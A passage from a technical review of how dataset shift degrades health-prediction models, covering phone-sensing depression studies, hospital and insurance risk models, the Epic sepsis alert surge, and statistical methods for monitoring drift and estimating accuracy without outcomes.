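The study also found that temperature and day length affected depression, which affected how much people walked. Bad weather can also reduce walking directly. A model trained in spring might therefore misclassify an ordinary winter drop in steps as depression, and one trained on a single year of data might treat winter itself as a symptom. Google's flu model similarly risked tracking the basketball season instead of flu.

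University terms create a similar problem. GLOBEM's data come from the same ten weeks each year, from late March to mid-June. This keeps the season constant between years, but within each year the days lengthen as exams approach, so a model cannot easily separate the effects of daylight from those of exams. Fan and colleagues give the example of two students who both move less, sleep badly and use their phones late at night. One is becoming depressed, and the other has exams and will soon return to normal.

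None of these studies trained a model in one season and tested it in another, so the loss of accuracy from a change of season is unknown. A direct test would use several years of data from the same people, training a model on one spring and testing it on the next spring and the next winter. Comparing the two results would separate the effect of season from that of elapsed time.

### When the sensors change

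In GLOBEM, about 14% of phone-use features, 29% of step features and 35% of sleep features were missing. The causes included flat batteries, failed uploads and students who withdrew permission for a sensor. A Fitbit that did not sync with the phone for several days could also discard its detailed records and keep only daily summaries.

Researchers often fill gaps in the data with a typical value, as both GLOBEM papers did where necessary. This makes a person with missing data look average. Xu and colleagues point out that severely depressed students may stop answering surveys or even charging their phones, so filling the gaps could hide the people it is most important to identify. The researchers also excluded anyone with more than 75% of their sensor data missing.

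A change in permissions can be worse than a gap in the data, because the data may still look complete. Suppose an operating system update stops an app from recording location unless it is open. A student who opens the app at home each evening to answer a survey would appear to spend every day there. A model could classify this as social withdrawal, with no sign of an error in the data.

Apps and devices also differ in what they collect. *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* describes an app from 2013 that recorded text message logs, conversations (but not their content) and how long the phone charged. A model that relied on these features could not run on the published GLOBEM datasets, which do not include them.

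Students in the GLOBEM study wore a Fitbit Flex 2 in 2018 and 2019 and an Inspire 2 in 2020 and 2021, so the change of device coincided with the pandemic. In 2021, the distance students travelled, measured by their phones, had almost recovered, but their step counts were still low. Xu and colleagues suggest that students were travelling by means other than walking. A tracker that counted fewer steps would produce the same pattern, although the researchers compared the two devices and found no significant difference.

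None of these studies measured accuracy before and after an operating system update. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained models on College Experience and tested them on GLOBEM, which uses different devices and software. Reorder could use only the features shared by both datasets, and its error for depression was 3.19. Guessing 3 for everybody would have been better, since that guess is never off by more than 3 points. TimeSRL could describe whatever features were available, and its error was 1.43, compared with 1.22 when it trained on GLOBEM itself. The two datasets also covered different students, so the change in devices and software may explain only part of the loss in accuracy.

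### Personal baselines and population models

A population model applies the same standard to everybody. A personal baseline compares people with their own usual behaviour, so that 4,000 steps a day could be normal for one person and a sharp drop for another. The GLOBEM researchers calculated such a version of each feature:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{q_{95}-q_5}$$

Here x is the day's value, and the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles come from the same person's data. If a student's median is 8,000 steps and the two percentiles are 10,000 steps apart, a day with 4,000 steps scores −0.4.

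This adjustment made the datasets more alike. In the companion study, a classifier's accuracy at identifying which of four datasets a record came from fell from 97% to 68%. But similar inputs do not guarantee better predictions, and neither GLOBEM paper isolates how much the adjustment improved depression detection. The adjustment can also remove useful information, because someone who is depressed throughout the study will look normal compared with their own baseline. A live system would also have to calculate that baseline without data from later weeks.

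The best evidence for using personal history comes from the 81 students who took part in both years of the companion study. Reorder's AUROC was 0.616 when it was trained on these students in one year and tested on them in the other, compared with 0.542 for the full datasets. Part of this gain may come from recognising people who are often depressed instead of detecting a change in their mood. The speech model tested in a retirement community had the same weakness.

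Personal baselines would not correct for a lockdown. If everybody's steps fall by half, everybody departs from their own baseline in the same week. A system could instead compare each person's change with the average change among other users at that time. If most people fell from 8,000 steps to 4,000, someone who fell from 8,000 to 2,000 would still stand out. None of these studies tested this correction. If a lockdown makes many people depressed at once, subtracting the average change would also remove some of the signs of their depression.

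## Hospital and insurance risk models: how much accuracy is lost over time

The phone studies followed a few hundred students, too few to measure a small loss of accuracy. Hospital and insurance records can cover more than a million people and already contain outcomes such as infections, admissions and deaths. Risk models built on these records mostly use diagnosis codes, laboratory results and prescriptions instead of speech or free text, but studies of these models give the best available estimates of how often and how much accuracy falls.

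### One infection model before and after going live

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model that estimated each patient's risk of infection every day at the University of Michigan's hospital. They trained the model, a logistic regression, on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 and ran it live from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the model could not change anybody's treatment.

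Developers usually test such a model on a research database, which receives processed records up to a week late, but a live model needs a faster data feed. Its results can differ from the earlier test because patients and care have changed, or because the feed supplies different data about the same patients. To separate these effects, the researchers extracted the same stays from the research database after the live year ended and scored them again.

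| Hospital stays | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ in the year and the last two in the data feed, so the loss in AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.778-0.767}_{\text{total: }0.011}=\underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{time: }-0.005}+\underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{data feed: }0.016}$$

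The passage of time slightly improved the ranking, so the data feed accounted for more than the total loss. These differences are small, and they are uncertain because only 157 patients in the first year and 188 in the second had the infection. The 95% interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The effect of the feed is probably better established than such intervals suggest, because the researchers resampled the two versions of the 2020–21 data independently, although both describe the same patients.

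The feed's main weakness was medication history, which it combined from the slow and fast databases. Replacing this history with the research database's version raised the AUROC for the first half of the live year from 0.769 to 0.787. The feed also failed completely on 10 of 356 days.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It worsened by 0.023 with time and by only 0.003 with the feed. The model scored 0.163, whereas one that gave everybody the average risk of 0.6% would score about 0.006. Its score implies that uninfected patients typically reached a predicted risk of about 40% at some point in their stay. Ötles and colleagues describe the model's calibration as fair, but its predictions are useful only for ranking patients. The Brier score worsened mostly because those predictions rose further.

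When the threshold stays fixed, higher scores lead to more flagged patients. The researchers chose a threshold that would have flagged the top 5% of scores in 2018–19. At that threshold, the model flagged about 28 patients for each infection it identified in 2019–20 and about 38 in live use.

### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined how common such losses are across many prediction tasks, using the records of 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The models predicted whether each of 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, would occur in the next three months. Each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 was a separate task, and 1,010 tasks had suitable data.

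For each task, they trained one model on the previous year and another on the current year, then tested both on new data from the current year. A task counted as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The same comparison would have helped with the Valencia call notes, because testing both models on the same year separates the effect of an outdated model from that of a harder year.

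The usual method follows one model from year to year. It missed 61 of the 98 tasks that Ji and colleagues identified as shifted, and flagged 35 that they did not. It can miss a shift when the older model's performance improves. For colonoscopy, the 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

The 98 shifted tasks are 9.7% of the total, and 62 of them were in 2020. Since there were 242 outcomes, at least a quarter of the tasks for 2020 had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% of those for earlier years. A typical model therefore lost little ranking ability over one ordinary year. Losses could still build up over several years, and the test did not detect any that affected only calibration.

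Changes in record-keeping caused some of the 36 shifts before 2020, 32 of which involved laboratory results. In 2018, for example, many laboratories adopted a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a new code. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function and still be marked wrong. When Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney-function codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

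In 2020 the pandemic changed which conditions appeared in the records. Diabetes claims became less common, while prescriptions for the diabetes drug metformin increased. Ji and colleagues infer that people were still ill but had fewer routine appointments. A model that used only diagnosis codes would have rated some of these patients as healthier than they were.

### How an average can hide a subgroup's loss

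Suppose a model detects 80% of cases, and a policy change cuts this to 40% in a group that accounts for 5% of all cases. Overall sensitivity falls only to 78%, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

A change in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, caused concept shift, and its effect was similarly uneven. When Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, their frequency in the claims data fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, who are more likely to have Medicare, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%.

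Ji and colleagues report that 93% of tasks had at least one affected subgroup. To find these groups, they marked the patients for whom the older model had made the larger error, then trained a decision tree to recognise such patients from their features and outcome. They tested the resulting groups on held-out patients.

The 93% is probably too high, because using the outcome to define a group can create a difference where nothing has changed. Suppose chance differences in the training data lead the older model to give women a risk of 10% and men 12%, and the newer one to give women 12% and men 10%. In a group of women who had the outcome and men who did not, the newer model ranks everybody correctly and the older one ranks everybody wrongly. Testing on held-out patients doesn't remove this problem, because the definition would select the same kind of group again. A hospital also cannot use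 such a group to decide whose predictions to distrust, because it does not yet know the outcomes. Groups defined only by age, diagnosis or insurance would give a lower but more useful figure.

### A decade of intensive care

A longer gap between training and testing can reduce accuracy more, though not for every outcome. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on records of intensive care patients admitted to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on admissions up to 2019. The networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Dataset shift was clearest for sepsis and long stays, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019.

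The researchers also tested methods for making models more robust. Some look for patterns that stay the same across several periods of labelled data. Others, including adversarial training, can also use unlabelled records to match the old and new data. The table applies the sepsis results to 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and assumes that doctors act on a predicted risk above 10%. The first row shows what doctors would have expected from the original test.

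| Training data | Test data | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–10 | 2008–10 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–16 | 2017–19 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–16, adversarial training with unlabelled 2017–19 records | 2017–19 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–19 | 2017–19 | 4 | 23 |

The outdated model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected. Ordinary training on data up to 2016 recovered the missed case, and adversarial training added almost nothing. Results were similar for the other outcomes and methods, with some robust models slightly better than ordinary ones and some worse. The abstract gives AUROC differences from −0.003 to 0.050 without making their direction clear. The 0.050 was probably a loss, since the study concludes that the methods failed.

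Automatic tuning tended to produce settings so weak that the robust methods hardly affected training, but stronger settings did not help either. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that matching old and new data fails when the outcome rate changes, a problem that also affected the cough classifiers.

### Heart-disease scores tested up to 2010

In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) refitted three standard risk scores and several machine-learning models to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over five years. They used English GP records linked to hospital and death records. They trained the models on patients whose five-year period began in 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients whose period began between 2000 and 2010.

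Every model's AUROC declined as the gap widened, and calibration worsened too. Calibration worsened most for heart failure, which fits prior shift because heart failure was the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially.

Li and colleagues then retrained the models each year. The AUROC varied by less than 2% between test years, but calibration hardly improved. They conclude that updating corrects concept shift but not prior shift. That cannot be a general rule, because a model trained on current patients also learns the current disease rate. More likely, calibration hardly improved because a five-year outcome takes five years to observe. The model tested on patients from 2006 was trained on patients whose five-year period began before 2000, so even a newly trained model reflected a disease rate that was years out of date.

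The numbers may not apply to the whole population, because the study excluded people without the disease whose records ended within five years. This removed about two-thirds of eligible people and made the diseases look more common than they were.

BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's whole medical history in order, was the most accurate model but also among the models whose accuracy fell most in new regions. On randomly held-out patients, its AUROC for heart failure was 0.954, compared with 0.895 for QRISK3, a score that British doctors use. In regions absent from the training data, BEHRT's AUROC fell by 0.044 and QRISK3's by 0.012, which reduced BEHRT's lead from 0.059 to 0.027.

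### Pretraining on large record collections

Another approach to robustness is to pretrain a model on unlabelled records, much as Wav2Vec and HuBERT were pretrained on unlabelled speech. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) used records from up to 1.8 million Stanford patients to train a network to predict which medical codes would appear on a patient's next recorded day. They then froze the network and used its embeddings in a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital, a long stay, readmission or a move to intensive care.

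The regressions were fitted to admissions from 2009 to 2012. For the tasks where performance visibly declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% with the best type of pretrained network and 7% with a regression on ordinary features. The pretrained networks also usually started with a higher AUROC. Pretraining on more patients helped further, though part of that gain may have come from the more recent records in the larger collections.

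*Drift Happens* (2026), a later and more general comparison of neural networks on data from three fields, found that frozen pretrained networks were less accurate at first than networks trained from start to finish on the task, but declined more steadily. It concludes that the features that make a model most accurate in the period it was trained on are the first to fail, which is consistent with BEHRT's larger losses.

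*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested ADAPT, a newer robust method, on archived records, using models from Mass General Brigham to make predictions for patients at Duke, another US health system. After two years, ADAPT's performance was 2.64% below that of a fresh model, while a model trained only on the latest year had lost 11.5%. A third method, Maximin, lost 1.77% over eight years, but its AUROC could be as low as 0.731 even when fresh, the poorest of the methods compared. A model that declines slowly can still end up less accurate than one that declines faster if it starts low enough, so comparisons of robust methods should report the final accuracy as well as the loss.

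### The surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts the model would generate at a common threshold, with at most one per patient per day.

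| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%. The rest of the increase must come from patients who were sicker than those before the pandemic, or from the model giving COVID-19 patients higher scores than their risk of sepsis justified.

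Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ji and colleagues describe Michigan's alerts as spurious, but the counts do not establish this. Pausing the alerts could have been sensible even if they were accurate, since accurate alerts also take up nurses' time, and hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

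Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so accuracy did not generally fall in live use. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The original's age may explain part of the difference, but the new version also has a different design and is trained further on each hospital's data. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

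The new version's score threshold for detecting 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold copied from one hospital to another could therefore miss many cases or give staff too many alerts.

A difference in how researchers count predictions can also look like a loss of accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Comparing a developer's figure of the first kind with a hospital's figure of the second would therefore suggest a large drop in accuracy even if the model performed equally well in both settings.

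### Live systems in 2026

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in live use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. None of the systems changed during that time. Systems A and B predicted sudden deterioration and sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict poor outcomes.

The study measured calibration by its slope, which is 1 if differences between patients' predicted log-odds match the real differences. System A's slope was 0.71, so its predictions exaggerated those differences. At that slope, a group of patients with nine times the predicted odds of another group has only about 4.8 times the actual odds.

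Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails before ranking. Systems A and B fit this pattern, as both lost only 0.01 of AUROC in their first six months while their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. System D is an exception because its AUROC had already dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 while its slope, at 0.95, was still compatible with 1.

Some of the decline may have occurred because clinicians, who could see these systems' predictions, prevented some of the predicted events. The patients with the highest scores would then have had fewer bad outcomes, making a correct model appear less accurate. Ötles and colleagues avoided this problem by running their model without showing clinicians its predictions.

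Two other studies assess ranking and calibration separately over longer periods. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 through a model trained on 2016 and 2017. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tested a 2016 model of severe tooth loss on US health survey respondents up to 2024.

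A live model can also differ from the one its developers tested. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that predicted death after surgery and ran at the University of California, Los Angeles, from May 2021 to December 2023. The original model used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. The live data system could supply only 32 of those inputs, and the live version scored 0.874. The drop of 0.051 is not a measure of the model's ageing, because the live version had fewer inputs and the original test had included outpatients, who rarely die and are easy to rank below other patients.

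The table compares these results, with ranking and calibration in separate columns.

| Source | System and kind of test | What changed | Time gap | AUROC, before and after | Calibration, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | Hospital infection, later data | Patients and care | 1 year | 0.778, 0.783 | Brier score 0.163, 0.186 |
| Ötles and colleagues | Hospital infection, silent live run | Data feed | None | 0.783, 0.767 | Brier score 0.186, 0.189 |
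| Guo and colleagues | Sepsis in intensive care, later data | Patients, care and records | About 9 years | Fell by 0.090 | Not compared here |
| Kopanitsa | A: deterioration, live | Mixed | Up to 2 years | 0.82, 0.78 | Slope 1.01, 0.71 |
| Kopanitsa | B: sepsis, live | Mixed | Up to 2 years | 0.80, 0.75 | Slope 0.99, 0.69 |
| Kopanitsa | C: diagnosis, live | Mixed | Up to 2 years | 0.84, 0.82 | Slope 1.02, 0.85 |
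| Kopanitsa | D: scans, live | Mixed | Up to 2 years | 0.86, 0.79 | Slope 1.03, 0.89 |
| Wingert and colleagues | Death after surgery, live | Inputs, patients and time | About 3 to 10 years | 0.925, 0.874 | Not compared here |
| *Simulation of covariate and concept drift* | Emergency admission, simulated live use | Patients and care, including the pandemic | 1 to 7 years | 0.860, 0.875 | Daily bed error 0.04, 7.42 |
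| *Algorithmovigilance* | Severe tooth loss, later survey data | Respondents and disease rate | 8 years | 0.864, 0.850 | Observed cases per predicted case 1.01, 0.79 |

Calibration worsened in every row that includes it, even the two where the AUROC rose. The admission model, for example, ranked patients at least as well as before, but a hospital that added up its probabilities to plan beds would have been wrong by an average of about seven beds a day. The model's starting error of 0.04 is misleadingly low because it was measured on the training data, where total predictions nearly always match total admissions.

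A single combined score can hide such a difference. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, tested six models on British heart operations from 2017 to 2019, and all declined on at least three of five measures. The study's main result, however, is an average of measures of ranking, calibration and clinical benefit. A reviewer quoted in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”* (2024) objected that this average is hard to interpret. A hospital would need the separate results, because recalibration can correct wrong probabilities but cannot restore a model's ability to rank patients by risk.

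Many studies do not report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), a systematic review, lists 13 studies of models that predict sudden kidney damage, and 11 of them did not report calibration. Among the studies that tested a model on both its original population and new patients, all but one found an equal or lower AUROC on the new patients.

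## Monitoring hospital models when outcomes arrive late

A hospital can check a model's accuracy and calibration only once it knows what happened to the patients. The wait is two weeks for a model that predicts death over that period, and it was five years for the heart-disease scores tested on English GP records. Until then, the hospital has only the model's inputs and predictions, so many monitoring systems raise an alarm when either changes. Two studies from 2025 used archived hospital records to examine whether accuracy falls when these changes occur.

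### Tests on single features

The simplest shift detectors compare one feature at a time between an old sample of patients and a new one. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list the usual tests. A t-test compares averages, and an F-test compares how spread out the values are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, using the statistic

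$$D=\max_x\left|F_{old}(x)-F_{new}(x)\right|$$

where F(x) is the share of patients whose value is at most x. If 30% of last year's patients and 42% of this month's are 50 or younger, the gap at age 50 is 12 percentage points. D is the largest gap at any age. The Anderson–Darling test is more sensitive to changes in rare, extreme values.

Tests on single features miss changes in how the features combine. Suppose half of all patients have a fast heart rate and half have low blood pressure. If these used to be the same patients and now no patient has both, each share is still one half, but the combination that suggests shock has disappeared.

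The result of a statistical test for shift depends partly on the number of patients. If the average age rises from 60.0 to 60.8, with a standard deviation of 20 years, a t-test on 200 patients from each period will probably not detect the change. With 10,000 from each period, the P value is about 0.005, but a difference of less than a year is unlikely to affect a model much.

### Fifty features, tested weekly

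Suppose a hospital tests 50 features every week at the 5% level, and none of them has changed. It should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the features are independent, 92% of weeks will have at least one. Features in medical records are usually related, so the alarms tend to cluster, but the average is still 2.5 a week.

The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A feature then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.1%, and the hospital can expect about 2.6 false alarms a year. But a real change must be larger, or affect more patients, before anyone notices it. Dolin and colleagues instead recommend limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With a limit of 10%, about nine alarms in ten should reflect a real change in the data, though not necessarily one that affects the model.

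### Jensen–Shannon distance and the dashi maps

A distance measures how large a change is, instead of how unlikely it would be by chance. The dashi library, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues released as free software, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same values, it starts from their average, M = ½(P + Q), and calculates

$$\text{JSD}(P\parallel Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

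The distance is the square root of this quantity. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 20% of patients one month and 40% the next. M is then 30% and the distance is 0.19. A rise from 20% to 22% gives a distance of only 0.02, however many patients there are.

The library displays changes in two ways. A data temporal map has the date along one axis and the feature's values along the other, with colour showing how common each value was. If a laboratory changes its units, for example, the coloured band jumps to a new height on the date of the change. The second plot draws each month or year as a point, using the distance between every pair of periods to place similar ones close together. A gradual trend appears as a path, a sudden change as a gap and a seasonal pattern as a cycle.

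To map many features at once, dashi first compresses them into two or three combined features. This makes the result easy to plot but discards information, so a change in a feature that contributes little to the combined features may not appear.

### Tests on the model's own outputs

A third kind of detector compares the model's predictions. This reduces dozens of features to one number per patient and gives little weight to changes in features that the model hardly uses. Under prior shift, the predictions can also reveal the new prevalence. If a model flags a share q of patients, rearranging the formula used earlier for tweets flagged as depressed gives the prevalence:

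$$\pi=\frac{q+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a rise in flagged patients from 17% to 24% means that prevalence has doubled from 10% to 20%. If something else caused the rise, such as a faulty sensor, this calculation gives the wrong prevalence with no warning.

None of these detectors can pick up a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs. For example, a new treatment could halve the death rate among some patients without changing their input features or the model's predictions.

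Shifts between subgroups are also easy to miss. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often do not record the attributes that define the relevant groups. For example, a screening tool tested at many sites might end up being used mostly in clinics with poor cameras, and a detector that has no data on cameras might not reveal the change.

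### Mortality models in Boston

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, tested whether changes in data coincide with changes in model performance. They used MIMIC-IV, a public archive from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. The patient died in hospital in 2.9% of these admissions. The inputs were each patient's age, sex, ethnic group, and broad categories of diagnosis and procedure.

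The researchers mapped the 12 years by Jensen–Shannon distance, and a clustering algorithm split them into 2008–14 and 2015–19. They then trained separate mortality models on each year, tested every model on all 12 years, and clustered the years again by how well models transferred between them. Clustering by the sensitivity of one type of model split the years into 2008–13 and 2014–19. Models generally did best on years in the same group as their training year.

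The two groupings differ only in where they place 2014. The study reports a P value of 0.02 for this match. Nearly all its other comparisons have P values between 0.02 and 0.03, and one has a P value of 0.08. These values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. If two unrelated series each split once, at random, at one of the 11 boundaries between years, the splits would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time.

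The match makes sense here because US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in 2015, and the models relied on those codes. The switch changed the categories even after the researchers had mapped both systems to common ones. The archive also disguises admission dates, so a patient's year may be off by one, which would explain a split in 2014. The researchers warn that this uncertainty about dates may exaggerate the separation, though their conclusions held when they used three-year groups instead.

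The study gives one convincing example of an input change that affected accuracy. It does not show how often an alarm would be right, because there was only one large break. It also did not test early warning, because the researchers compared all the years retrospectively.

### Harmful shifts in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined a wider range of changes. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards from 2010 to August 2020. The network made a new prediction every day from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. The researchers replayed the records in date order to imitate live use, but no doctor used the predictions.

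To choose a detector, they added noise to the records or swapped features, then compared how well different methods detected the changes. The best method compared the network's outputs using maximum mean discrepancy, the distance used on the cough recordings. In the replay, they applied it to a rolling 14-day window.

The detector found differences between age groups, between patients admitted from different places, and between teaching and community hospitals. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which measures heart damage. At another hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. One changed in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during Ontario's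 first lockdown.

Some of the shifts came with large drops in performance. The AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 with both blood-test changes, and the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26 with the BNP change. These figures come from a search through many diagnosis groups, some of them small, so the largest drops are probably exaggerated. When the researchers moved a model from community to teaching hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. It rose by 0.07 for younger patients, although their precision-recall measure fell.

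One repair was to train on all seven hospitals, which raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both teaching and community hospitals. Community hospitals did slightly better with a model trained only on community hospitals. Adding more community data to a model steadily reduced its accuracy at teaching hospitals.

The researchers also let the detector trigger retraining. They found that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that using 60 days of recent data gave the best results. The paper reports that during the pandemic the AUROC was 0.44 higher than for a model left unchanged. This is hard to believe because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but the paper's scores for separate diagnosis groups are between 0.75 and 0.87. A gain of 0.04 would fit the paper's other results. The researchers also appear to have chosen the retraining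 settings on the same 18 months of data used to measure the gain.

### Alarms with no loss

Both studies found input changes that coincided with lost accuracy, but neither reports what share of alarms were followed by a loss. A change can also make a model's task easier. Fernández-Narro and colleagues used dashi on 2.6 million emergency call notes from Valencia, dated 2014 to 2025, and found a visible change in March 2020. Models that predicted life-threatening calls performed unusually well on notes from 2020, whichever years they had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the lockdown, which reduced the variety of emergencies. Retraining in response to that alarm would have wasted effort, and a model fitted only to lockdown calls might have done worse afterwards. Much of the change in the notes after 2013 was also harmless.

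Dolin and colleagues therefore propose two stages. A hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it collects outcomes and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it chose in advance. This reduces the number of outcomes the hospital has to collect, but a first stage that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. To catch such shifts, a hospital could also check outcomes for a small random sample of patients, even when the first test finds no change.

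### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

While it waits for outcomes, a hospital can estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model is well calibrated and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, the answer has a 90% chance of being right. The expected accuracy over n patients is the average

$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

where p is the predicted probability of illness. Take three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies the first as ill and the other two as well. Its probabilities for the chosen answers are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which give an expected accuracy of 0.73.

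The same probabilities can be used to estimate sensitivity. The expected number of ill patients is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the model flags only the first patient, who accounts for 0.9 of them. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 0.9/1.6, or 56%. Sensitivity is more useful than accuracy for rare outcomes. In the Boston data, a model that predicted survival for everybody would have been 97% accurate while missing every death.

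If the probabilities are not calibrated, they need adjusting first. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, MOVAL, that does this separately for each class. One of its methods divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Using one temperature for all classes can go wrong when one class is rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. On realistic image-classification tasks, MOVAL reduced the error in estimated performance by 43% compared with earlier methods. Li and colleagues tested it only on images, not on hospital records or speech.

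Any estimate of this kind fails under concept shift. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 90% risk of a complication, and 900 out of 1,000 such patients used to develop it. If better care cuts the true risk to 50%, only 500 will. The patients' records look the same, so the model still predicts a 90% risk and the estimated accuracy stays at 90%, but the real accuracy is 50%. Prior shift causes a similar error unless someone first corrects the probabilities for the new prevalence. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources (2022)*, which used a related method on telescope data, warns that the method can underestimate a change in performance under concept shift.

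Covariate shift is the favourable case because the mix of patients changes but the probability of the outcome for a given kind of patient does not. Even then, the model must be well calibrated for the kinds of patient who have become more common. In practice, calibration seems to be the first thing to deteriorate as hospital models age.

### Sequential monitoring once outcomes arrive

If a hospital recalculates the model's accuracy every month as outcomes come in, the repeated tests cause false alarms, just as testing many features does, and each monthly figure may rest on very few cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 61 patients who had the outcome, which means about 2,100 admissions at Boston's death rate.

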